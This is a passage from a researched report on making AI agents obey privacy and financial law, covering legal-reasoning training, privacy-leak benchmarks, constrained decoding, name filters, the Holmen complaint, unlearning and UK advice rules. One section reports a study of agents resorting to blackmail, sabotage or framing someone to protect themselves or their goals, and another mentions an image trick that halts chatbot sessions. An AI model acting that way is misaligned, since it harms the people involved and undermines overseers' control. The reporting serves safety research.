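The HIPAA scores in the table are consistent with a test set of 43 cases, close to a fifth of 211 (about 42), and correspond exactly to 33, 35, 37 and 38 correct answers. Reinforcement learning therefore led to one more correct answer on HIPAA. By the same arithmetic, it led to three more on about 628 GDPR cases and no more on the 600 AI Act cases.

This is hard to see in the average, which gives the three laws equal weight. One HIPAA case moves the HIPAA score by 2.3 points and the average by 0.78, more than four fifths of the 0.93-point gain. The final HIPAA score is also uncertain, since 38 correct out of 43 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 95%.

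The mix of verdicts is a bigger problem for measuring whether a model catches leaks. Only 19 of the 211 HIPAA cases are prohibited disclosures, so the test set probably has about four. A model that never answered "prohibited" but got every other case right would score about 91%, higher than the trained model's 88.37%. About 78% of the GDPR cases are prohibited, so a model could score 78% on them by answering "prohibited" every time.

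Hu and colleagues repeated the training on three newer Qwen3 models. All three improved on average, but their HIPAA scores all fell. The two larger models each got one fewer case right, which means little, while the smallest fell from 81.39% to 67.44%, a loss of six cases. Qwen3-8B had scored 90.69% on HIPAA before any legal training, better than the best model in the table. A provider starting from a recent model may have little to gain on HIPAA from this method, but the test set is too small to tell.

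Reinforcement learning had only a tiny effect on the models' verdicts, but it helped more with a related skill, picking out the sender, recipient, subject or information type in a case. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on this task rose from 71.75% after imitation to 75.33%. Accuracy on LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, rose from 69.67% to 72.52%. The training thus seems to have taught the models something general about reading legal cases.

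### Practice cases written from the statute

Court cases are a narrow source of examples because most concern companies' past conduct and few concern a chatbot's replies. In *Safety Compliance*, a second paper from the same university group, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) instead generated cases from the text of the law. They arranged the AI Act and the GDPR as trees, branching from chapters to articles to clauses. For each path from the top of a tree to the end of a branch, they had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 write one case that the provision prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half of which they kept for testing.

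The design fixes two weaknesses of the first experiment by including cases for every part of each law and balancing the verdicts so that guessing scores 50%.

The team trained Qwen3-8B in the same two stages, imitation and then reinforcement learning, and called the result Compliance Reasoner. The reward changed slightly, to 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 1/9 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 10/9 for a correct verdict.

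| Model (% correct) | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.41 | 65.42 |
| Context Reasoner, 8B version | 57.24 | 62.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.03 | 64.03 |
| Compliance Reasoner after imitation | 63.66 | 75.69 |
| Compliance Reasoner after reinforcement learning | 66.86 | 77.27 |

Reinforcement learning made a more believable difference here, about 27 of 842 AI Act cases and 8 of 506 GDPR cases. But Compliance Reasoner still gets one in three AI Act cases wrong.

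Context Reasoner's scores are more worrying because it had trained on thousands of cases under these same two laws, yet it did only about as well on the new cases as a model with no legal training. What it had learned evidently depended on the style of case as well as on the law.

DeepSeek-V3.1 also did poorly, although it had written the cases and the reasoning that Compliance Reasoner imitated. One explanation is that writing a prohibited case on request is easier than recognising one. Another is that some of the cases don't clearly deserve their labels, and that Compliance Reasoner partly learned how DeepSeek-V3.1 writes when asked for a prohibited case. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 50 cases per law and gave high marks for fit with the law, coherence and relevance. Those ratings suggest the cases are of good quality, but they don't show whether the students would have chosen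 the same labels without seeing them.

### From verdicts to messages

Neither experiment tested whether a model withholds information. A model might correctly judge that a hospital may not send a patient's scan to her employer, yet still attach the scan when it has her whole file open and the employer's HR department writes to ask why she is off work.

A test question makes it clear that there is a legal issue. One of the published HIPAA cases, in which a citizen asked the City of Plainfield for details of its employees' health insurance, even includes a statement that disclosure could infringe the employees' privacy. An agent asked to write an email has to notice the issue itself while writing. It must also decide whether to include each fact, whereas a test question requires only one verdict on a completed event.

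Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original base model in Context Reasoner, judged 88% of the GDPR cases correctly. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark that examines what an agent finally sends or does, it leaked sensitive information in 52.4% of its helpful responses. PrivacyLens uses social norms and different situations, so the two figures do not measure the same knowledge. They do show that a model can judge most cases correctly and still leak information often.

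The PrivacyLens figure comes from an experiment that trained behaviour directly. Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4 write about 700 tasks, such as making a booking by email. The model receives a mixture of facts about the user without being told which are appropriate to share. For a booking, it needs the name, the date and the number of guests, and should leave out the user's finances and medical history. The reward depends on the message that the model writes:

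```
reward = share of required items included − share of restricted items included
```

A perfect message earns 1, a message with all three required items and the medical history earns 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and an empty message earns 0. A reply in the wrong format earns −1. Unlike a reward for correct verdicts, this scoring discourages over-refusal as well as leaks.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan's 2026 doctoral dissertation, reports results on PrivacyLens. The table shows the percentage of helpful responses that leaked. Leaving out unhelpful responses prevents a model from improving its score by refusing everything.

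| Model | Untrained | Told to reason about contextual integrity | Trained as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 46.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 45.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2 | 44.4 | 34.4 |

The improvement was substantial and carried over from short synthetic tasks to long conversations with tools. Helpfulness stayed roughly the same. But about a third of the helpful responses still leaked restricted information, a rate no hospital could accept. GPT-4 also labeled what counted as restricted in the training tasks, so the models learned general discretion but not HIPAA's exceptions.

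Lan's reward has a weakness for legal use, because a message can make up for a leak by being more complete. *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prevents this. Under its reward, any leak makes the score negative, and a helpful message that leaks scores even lower than an unhelpful one that leaks just as much. Cheng, Ye and colleagues trained groups of three models to draft, check and revise a message, which cut leakage by up to 12.32% with similar helpfulness. They also class a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues, evidently Context Reasoner, as having learned to understand regulations but not having been shown to act on them.

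Cheng and colleagues counted how often at least one of ten attempts at the same task leaked. This matters in deployment because a model's replies vary and a company's agent handles the same kind of request many times. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reproduces figures from another benchmark, where GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times.

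Newer agents still leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer, and twelve of them leaked it in more than half of the scenarios. Some of the most useful agents were also among those that leaked the most.

### How far training carries over

A provider cannot train a model on every disclosure an agent might face, so the value of a training-time constraint depends on how well it generalises. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns misconduct other than improper disclosure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an agent could protect itself or its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

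Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced misconduct to about 3%, and more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on situations like the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour.

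A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well on the test and better in the audits. This is encouraging for methods like Context Reasoner, because a model that had practised judging other people's situations behaved better in its own. But the quality of the explanations was crucial. Misconduct rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Context Reasoner's imitation stage includes explanations, but its reinforcement learning rewards a verdict equally whether the reasons for it are good or bad.

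Anthropic's experience also suggests a limit on training through questions and answers. Nearly all the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this lack of training with tools was largely responsible for the models' misconduct when they acted as agents. Adding tool descriptions to some of the training conversations and varying the instructions produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. A provider that wants an agent to obey HIPAA should probably include training examples in which the agent has patient records open and an email to send.

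It is uncertain how much of this applies to law. Blackmail is wrong in nearly every setting, so a general improvement in character would reduce it. But whether a hospital may tell an employer about a workplace injury depends on a specific exception, which a model can't work out from good character alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, which suggests that developers cannot yet predict this reliably from the training examples alone. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a well-argued legal explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict or what it will do next time.

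### When the law changes

In 2024 the US health department amended HIPAA's privacy rule to bar hospitals and insurers from disclosing records for investigations into people who had sought or provided lawful reproductive healthcare. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down most of the change in *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*. A model trained on verdicts from the months in between would keep applying the ban and refuse some disclosures that the law now permits.

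To remove the ban from a model's weights, the provider has to find the training cases whose verdicts have changed, relabel them, produce new reasoning and train again, whereas a ban in a gate or a manual could simply be deleted. The provider then has to retest the other rules, because training on several laws at once can make a model worse at one of them, as the Qwen3 models' HIPAA scores show.

Computing is a small part of the cost for models of this size. Hu and colleagues spent about $100 on DeepSeek-R1's answers for Context Reasoner and about a month of GPU hours on all the experiments. Reliable cases are harder to get, because no court has applied a new law on the day it takes effect. A provider could generate cases from the new text, as was done for Compliance Reasoner, but lawyers would then have to check the labels.

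The EU's new rule on tipping off replaces the old one on a set date, but a model trained on the old rule can't start following the new one that day unless the provider replaces the model. The old law often still governs what happened before the change, so a model that answers questions about past disclosures needs both versions and a way to tell which applies. A deployer that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it and has to wait for the provider or override the old rule with instructions.

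Training the new rule on top of the old one may also have unexpected effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models developed different values. The same update could therefore lead two models to apply a new law differently, depending on what each had learned earlier.

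Lan suggests keeping the rules that may change outside the model's weights. An organisation's current policy can supply the lists of required and restricted information, and the model can learn to apply any list it receives. When the law changes, the organisation then needs to update the list, and to retrain the model only if it doesn't apply lists well enough.

Several tests suggest that instructions and checks at the time of use can prevent many privacy leaks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that an instruction to check each flow of information cut the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 from 17.4% to 7.3% in tasks with two tools, but only from 22.6% to 16.4% with three. In *Capable but Careless*, measures that required no retraining reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents more useful. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cut privacy failures by 53% to 80% by having agents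 reason about who would receive the information and what they could infer from it, though some models became less useful. These are also soft constraints, and in the benchmark that Schneier on Security cites, instructions about privacy led models to share everything or nothing.

Facts about individuals are even harder to keep current in the weights than rules, since the GDPR gives people rights to have their data corrected or erased. A provider can at least test a rule update by writing pairs of cases that differ only in whether the disclosure took place before or after the change, and checking that the agent's messages differ where the law does. It should also include cases that the change did not affect, because a model that has learned to be more cautious about one kind of record may start withholding others.

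## One person's data, blocked word by word during generation

A company can correct an error in a customer's record, but a language model has no separate record for each person. Its weights influence all its answers, so it is unclear where to make a correction. This became a legal problem when ChatGPT produced a false account of a crime.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year sentence. But according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), Holmen does come from Trondheim, where the story was set, and does have three sons, with an age gap similar to the one in the story.

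noyb is a privacy organisation in Vienna that brings cases on people's behalf. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office mostly did sales work and made no real decisions about the model. The case moved to Ireland anyway. noyb recorded in June 2025 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, and it still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026.

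Three provisions of the GDPR bear on a case like this.

| Provision | Duty | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data accurate, and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay | The model composes each answer afresh |
| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data when the person asks | There is no entry to edit |
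| Erasure, Article 17 | Erase data when the person asks and a listed ground applies, such as unlawful use, subject to exceptions such as freedom of expression | Nobody can point to one person's data in the weights |

noyb relied on the duty of accuracy, which applies whether or not anyone asks for a correction. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) the organisation's lawyers reply that a disclaimer cannot remove a legal duty. OpenAI's better defence is probably the word "reasonable", since the GDPR does not demand steps that no company could take.

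### Whether an invented statement is personal data

All three duties apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. False information also qualifies, since the GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal data. The EU's data protection authorities took the same view in a 2007 opinion.

Statements that nobody would take as fact are the harder cases. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user had asked for a crime novel with Holmen as the villain, OpenAI could have argued that the novel contained no information about him. Holmen asked a factual question and got an answer with his full name and home town, so his case looks much stronger.

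Meyerdierks and Jansen also point out that a model generates a false story like this rather than copying it from incorrect training data. The story may therefore not exist anywhere in the model until someone asks. This makes an order to erase it difficult to interpret, even if the answer is plainly personal data.

noyb had raised the problem of correction a year earlier, over a less dramatic error. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure, whom IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* presumes to be noyb's founder, Max Schrems. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. noyb objected that the false date would remain in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shares.

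That complaint also went to Ireland. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and that an Irish complaints unit received it in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the complaint still pending after two years and five months.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

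In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". It would stop partway through an answer, delete what it had written and show an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect and attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter. The New York Times' *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* and The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) give further details.

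| Name | Possible reason for the block | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT had falsely accused him of bribery, and he threatened to sue | Agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements |
| Jonathan Turley, American law professor | ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him | Nothing specific, and Turley said it never contacted him |
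| Jonathan Zittrain, American law professor | Unknown; he said he had not asked for it | Nothing specific |
| David Faber, American news anchor | Unknown | Nothing specific |
| Guido Scorza, Italian lawyer | He tests data protection rules on himself | Nothing specific |
| David Mayer | Unknown | A tool had flagged the name by mistake, since fixed |

An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. False accusations do not fully explain which names ChatGPT blocked, because Ars Technica found that it would still print the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

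Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API could generate the names normally, so the block was probably an external filter on the ChatGPT service, not a change to the model. Such a filter can only interrupt an answer, whereas constrained decoding keeps the forbidden words out as the model writes, so the answer can continue.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software usually draws one at random in those proportions. Constrained decoding adds a monitor, a program that decides for each token whether the text could still become an allowed text if that token came next. Every token that fails gets a probability of zero. The software then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

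```
new p(token) = p(token) / S   if the monitor accepts the text so far + token
             = 0              otherwise

S = total p of all accepted tokens
```

Suppose a company must keep the name "Anna Berg" out of its agent's replies. The agent has written "The treasurer was Anna", and the model gives "Berg" a probability of 0.96, a comma 0.03 and "Smith" 0.01. Blocking "Berg" leaves a total probability of 0.04, so rescaling raises the comma to 0.75 and "Smith" to 0.25. The constraint has worked as coded to protect Anna Berg's data, but one time in four the agent now makes a false statement about someone else, that Anna Smith was the treasurer.

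The monitor has to look ahead, because an unfinished text that breaks a rule can still become compliant as more is written. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of odd numbers with an even total. A model that has written "1+2" can still succeed by adding digits, as in "1+221", but not by adding a plus sign, which would fix the even number 2 as one of the terms. The monitor should therefore accept another digit and reject the plus sign.

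Nagy and colleagues define two properties that a monitor should have. It is sound if every unfinished text it accepts can still become an allowed text, and complete if it accepts every unfinished text that can. An unsound monitor lets the model continue texts that can no longer become allowed, and an incomplete one causes over-refusals.

Constrained decoding as a whole is sound if every text it returns is allowed. Nagy and colleagues show that it is sound even with an unsound monitor, as long as the software correctly checks the finished text before returning it. This guarantee is strong but requires an exact test. A program can test whether a text contains "Anna Berg", but no program can test in general whether a text is true of Holmen. A provider that wants the guarantee therefore has to replace the legal condition with something simpler, such as a list of words.

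The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model will finish its output. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must write structured data and keeps opening brackets. Each bracket is acceptable because the model could still close them all later, but it may reach its length limit first. To prevent this, the paper uses a monitor that accepts a token only if the model can still complete an allowed text in the space left. Running out of space matters little when the rule bans a name, since a reply without the name is allowed wherever it stops, but an unfinished tool call may be useless.

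### How masking distorts the answer

Removing tokens one step at a time also changes how often the model gives each allowed answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to identify someone whose name is blocked, and the model can begin with either opening A, "His name is", or opening B, "I can't identify him". The blocked name appears in 99% of the continuations of A, while all continuations of B are allowed.

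| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of continuations allowed | 1% | 100% |
| Probability of an allowed text | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Share of all allowed probability | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| How often step-by-step masking picks it | 90% | 10% |

The monitor accepts both openings because each can still lead to an allowed text, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. If the model picks A, it has to finish with one of the few continuations that avoid the name, and many of those will be wrong names. If the allowed answers had kept their original relative probabilities, the model would have declined to identify the man in 91.7% of cases.

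A simple way to avoid the distortion is to let the model write a whole reply, discard it if it contains the name, and try again. In this example 10.9% of drafts pass, so the model needs about nine drafts on average. If only one draft in a thousand contained the name, redrafting would add almost no computation. Redrafting is probably the better choice for most name bans, but Dang and colleagues note that it becomes impractical when very few drafts would pass.

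For those cases they keep several partial drafts at once and favour the ones that seem likely to end in an allowed text. A much simpler statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, estimates this likelihood. In tests on tool calls, database queries and sentences built from given keywords, this method came close to the undistorted distribution with far fewer drafts than ordinary masking needed.

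### A test with forbidden words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five other words printed on the card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards to compare several ways of keeping words out of a model's text. They asked two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for descriptions of up to 30 words.

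A description complied only if it avoided the forbidden words, any word with the same root, and the answer itself. The table gives the percentage that complied.

| Method | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Instructions listing the words | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Masking chosen in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
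| Checking each finished word | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering internal features | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Masking worked better than instructions for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, instructions worked better. Masking still kept out every forbidden word, but the answer was not on the banned list, and gpt-oss-20b revealed the answer in 7.7% of its descriptions with masking, compared with 2.1% with instructions. A model that reasons can probably plan a description around the forbidden words, whereas a mask only removes words as they come up, and the answer may be the most natural word left.

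The instructions did not explicitly forbid the answer either, so adding it to the mask would have been an easy fix in the game. The same fix is harder in law because the model can switch to an expression that the provider did not think to list.

The mask also blocked far too many tokens, an average of 469 per card, because it blocked any token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's root. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", so the software banned anything resembling "per" (for) and "la" (the). This removed 2,171 tokens, including some used in ordinary words such as "larghezza" (width). A ban on the surname Hood could similarly block tokens used in ordinary English words.

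Checking each finished word is more precise. The software lets the model complete a word, compares its root with the forbidden ones, and, if the root matches one, goes back to try again. It can therefore block "Berg" but allow "Bergman". The check should have made forbidden words impossible, but about 1% of the descriptions from gpt-oss-20b with reasoning still contained one.

Steering is meant to suppress the idea behind a word. Candussio and colleagues found the internal feature of Gemma that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, then pushed the model's activations away from those features as it wrote. Compliance was far lower than with a plain instruction. In 45% of the steered descriptions that people read, the model switched into another language, such as English or French, where an Italian word list would not catch a forbidden word.

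Readers of the descriptions also tried to guess the answers. They guessed correctly for 38% of the descriptions written under word-level constraints and 23% of those written under instructions. The samples are small (the percentages are consistent with 24 of 63 guesses and 15 of 64), so the difference could be due to chance. A correct guess is a success in Taboo, but if the answer were a person whose identity the law protects, it would mean the description had revealed that identity.

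### Why blocking a name does not erase the data

A name does not reliably identify one person. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that there are many David Mayers. One of them, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had his travel plans thwarted and his payments frozen because a Chechen rebel on a watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether his case was related to the block.

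The filter matches a string of letters and does not identify what contextual integrity calls the subject, the person the information is about. Blocking a name therefore causes over-refusals for everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also reports that an attacker could stop a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint lettering in an image.

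A language agent has a further problem because it also writes its tool calls in tokens. If it can never write "Anna Berg", it can't search the company's records for her name, even when she has asked it to register an objection or delete her account. The company would do better to apply the constraint only to messages for people who may not receive her data.

Blocking a name also doesn't block descriptions of the person. The GDPR protects people who can be identified indirectly, and a text saying that a father of three from Trondheim killed two of his sons might identify Holmen without naming him. Adding "Trondheim" to the list would block every mention of a city of some 200,000 people and still leave other ways to describe him.

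Finally, blocking a name does not change the model's weights. The names that stopped ChatGPT in 2024 still worked through the programming interface, so whatever the models had learned about those people remained available there. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, says people may be able to have certain information kept out of ChatGPT's responses. It says this is sometimes called an "erasure" request, although information can be kept out of responses without being removed from the model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's form also warned that a request did not guarantee removal, because the company weighs it against public interests such as access to information.

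Web search solved Holmen's own problem without a block, at least on the surface. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped telling the story once it began searching the web for information about people. The harness now gives the model search results to base its answer on. noyb argues that incorrect data may remain in the model and that only retraining could make erasure certain. But if the model invented the story from scattered true facts, a retrained model could invent another one.

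### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. A common method is to train the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities.

Experiments published in 2024 suggest that unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models after storing their weights less precisely, which companies commonly do to save memory. Before this compression, models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83%.

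Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Later methods may do better, but a provider that claims to have erased someone's data should be able to pass tests like this, not just show that the model no longer prints the data in ordinary use.

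Unlearning also needs a set of data to forget. In Holmen's case no article about the murders existed, so the provider could target only the false answer or the true facts about him. noyb's request to fine-tune the model towards accurate results could also mean training it on more of Holmen's personal data. Teaching the model to say that it has no reliable information about private individuals would avoid this, but it would be only a soft constraint.

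### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have accepted less than full correction, at least provisionally. Italy's data protection authority let ChatGPT return in April 2023 after OpenAI offered people a way to have inaccurate information erased, though OpenAI maintained at the time that correcting it was technically impossible.

European authorities have also disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, and that people can therefore demand the correction or erasure of a model's outputs but not of anything in the model. On that view, an effective block might be enough. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, declined to give one answer for all models. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the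 chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The Board mentions unlearning as a possible response when people show that a model repeats their data. It also accepts that, if lesser measures would not work, an authority may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed at least one complaint against OpenAI on the basis of a filter. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), a person who had complained through the Dutch authority wanted a copy of all personal data about them that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person, but that it could search for a specific identifier. It searched for the complainant's verified email address and did not find it. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future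 training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The Commission asked the complainant to object if this was unsatisfactory, received no reply and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It therefore never ruled on whether filtering future training data satisfies the GDPR, and the promise did not change the models OpenAI had already trained. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI companies, has separate headings for transparency, the right to object and data minimisation, but none for accuracy or erasure. Holmen's complaint and the one about the birth date could still lead the Commission to decide whether a company that cannot correct a model may instead stop it from printing the error.

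## The UK limit on financial advice, enforced by filters

An agent can recommend an investment in almost any words, so a company can't block financial advice with a list of forbidden strings the way OpenAI could block a name in ChatGPT's answers. UK law also treats the same recommendation differently depending on who gives it and what they know about the customer. To keep its agent within this law, a company needs an external filter that takes into account both the meaning of a reply and some facts outside it.

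### Which advice needs authorisation

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids companies from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises most firms and gives each one permission for particular activities. Advising on investments is one such activity, defined in Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order (*PART II SPECIFIED ACTIVITIES*). The definition "differs depending on the person giving the advice", according to the FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*.

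For a firm with no authorisation, the definition covers any advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. For a firm authorised for another regulated activity, such as a bank, it covers only personal recommendations. Under *PART II SPECIFIED ACTIVITIES*, a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation made only to the public is not personal. In both cases, the definition excludes general remarks about shares and cash, because they don't concern a particular investment.

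Since 6 April 2026 the law has had a further category called targeted support. It lets firms make recommendations for groups of consumers with similar characteristics and circumstances (A&O Shearman, *UK lays SI to create new regulated activity of providing targeted support*, 2026). A firm that provides targeted support is not advising on investments under Article 53 (Radmore, *Treasury makes Targeted Support amendment regulations*), but it still needs permission because targeted support is a regulated activity in its own right. According to a note on the FCA Handbook's page on advice, the FCA has not yet revised its guidance for this change.

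Suppose a 58-year-old user says she plans to retire at 67 and keeps her whole personal pension in cash. She asks whether to move it into the fictional Northgate Growth Fund. The table gives four possible answers and their likely legal categories.

| Answer | Feature that decides the category | Category | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northgate Growth holds about 80% shares and charges 0.4% a year. Its price can fall sharply." | Facts, with no view on whether to buy | General information | Any company |
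| "Northgate Growth is one of the best funds on the market." | A view on the merits of a named fund | Advice, but not a personal recommendation | Any authorised firm |
| "We suggest Northgate Growth for people who hold only cash and are at least five years from retirement." | A suggestion for a group | Targeted support | A firm with permission for targeted support |
| "You won't need this money for nine years, so you should move it into Northgate Growth." | Her own circumstances | Personal recommendation | A firm with permission to advise |

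Other rules, such as those on financial promotions, can still apply to all four. But under Article 53 a bank may praise the fund even if it has no permission to advise, while an AI company with no authorisation may not. The law is stricter for the company that knows less about finance, which makes sense if Parliament wanted only supervised firms to comment on investments.

The praise for the fund is the hardest of the four to classify. It is plainly not personal in a newsletter that the bank sends to everyone. But if the bank's agent writes the same sentence to a woman who has just described her pension and retirement plans, she will probably take it as a recommendation for her. A regulator could well agree that the agent presented the fund as suitable or took her circumstances into account.

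A reply may not show whether a firm based its recommendation on someone's circumstances, because that depends on how the firm reached it. Language models make the problem worse because anything in the conversation can influence the answer. A deployer could test for this by changing the user's age from 58 to 30 and asking again. If the agent names a different fund, the first recommendation probably depended on the user's age, even if the reply never mentioned it. If the agent names the same fund, the test is less conclusive, because that fund might suit both ages. A stronger safeguard is to have a separate model write any comment on a fund and have the harness always withhold the user's details from that model.

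American law treats personalised advice differently. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition does not require a personal recommendation. Personal circumstances matter because the Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters that gave the same impersonal advice to every reader. The provider of a chatbot that answers a user's question about her own pension would probably struggle to qualify for the exclusion, although if the chatbot is free, the provider might argue that it receives no compensation.

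### The 2026 dispute over general-purpose chatbots

The FCA has been more lenient with AI companies than the wording of Article 53 suggests. According to Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated financial advice. The "perimeter", the boundary around the activities that need authorisation, became a subject of open dispute during 2026.

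In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board had commissioned, reported that about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them know they have no formal route to compensation. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, so Mills also saw chatbots as a way to help people who otherwise get none. Regulated firms complained that they could not offer the personalised support that unregulated chatbots already provide.

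Mills judged the boundary between advice and guidance to be clear when a person uses AI as a tool, less clear when the AI makes recommendations and the person decides, and hard to maintain when the AI prepares an action and the person only approves it. He recommended that the FCA review how the boundary works in conversation and whether general-purpose tools meet the test of acting "by way of business", and that it complete the review within three to six months (by January 2027). Mills thought guidance could provide early clarity without a change in the law, but he also wanted the FCA to seek new powers in the longer term.

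A government plan for AI in finance called for a similar study by the FCA. According to Retail Banker International, the plan also urged firms to consider shared voluntary wording to help consumers tell regulated from unregulated guidance.

Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, argued in August that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny". He tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. The text of Article 53 gives his objection some support. A chatbot telling a user that a named fund is a good buy looks like advice on the merits of a particular investment, and an unauthorised company can't rely on the narrower test for personal recommendations.

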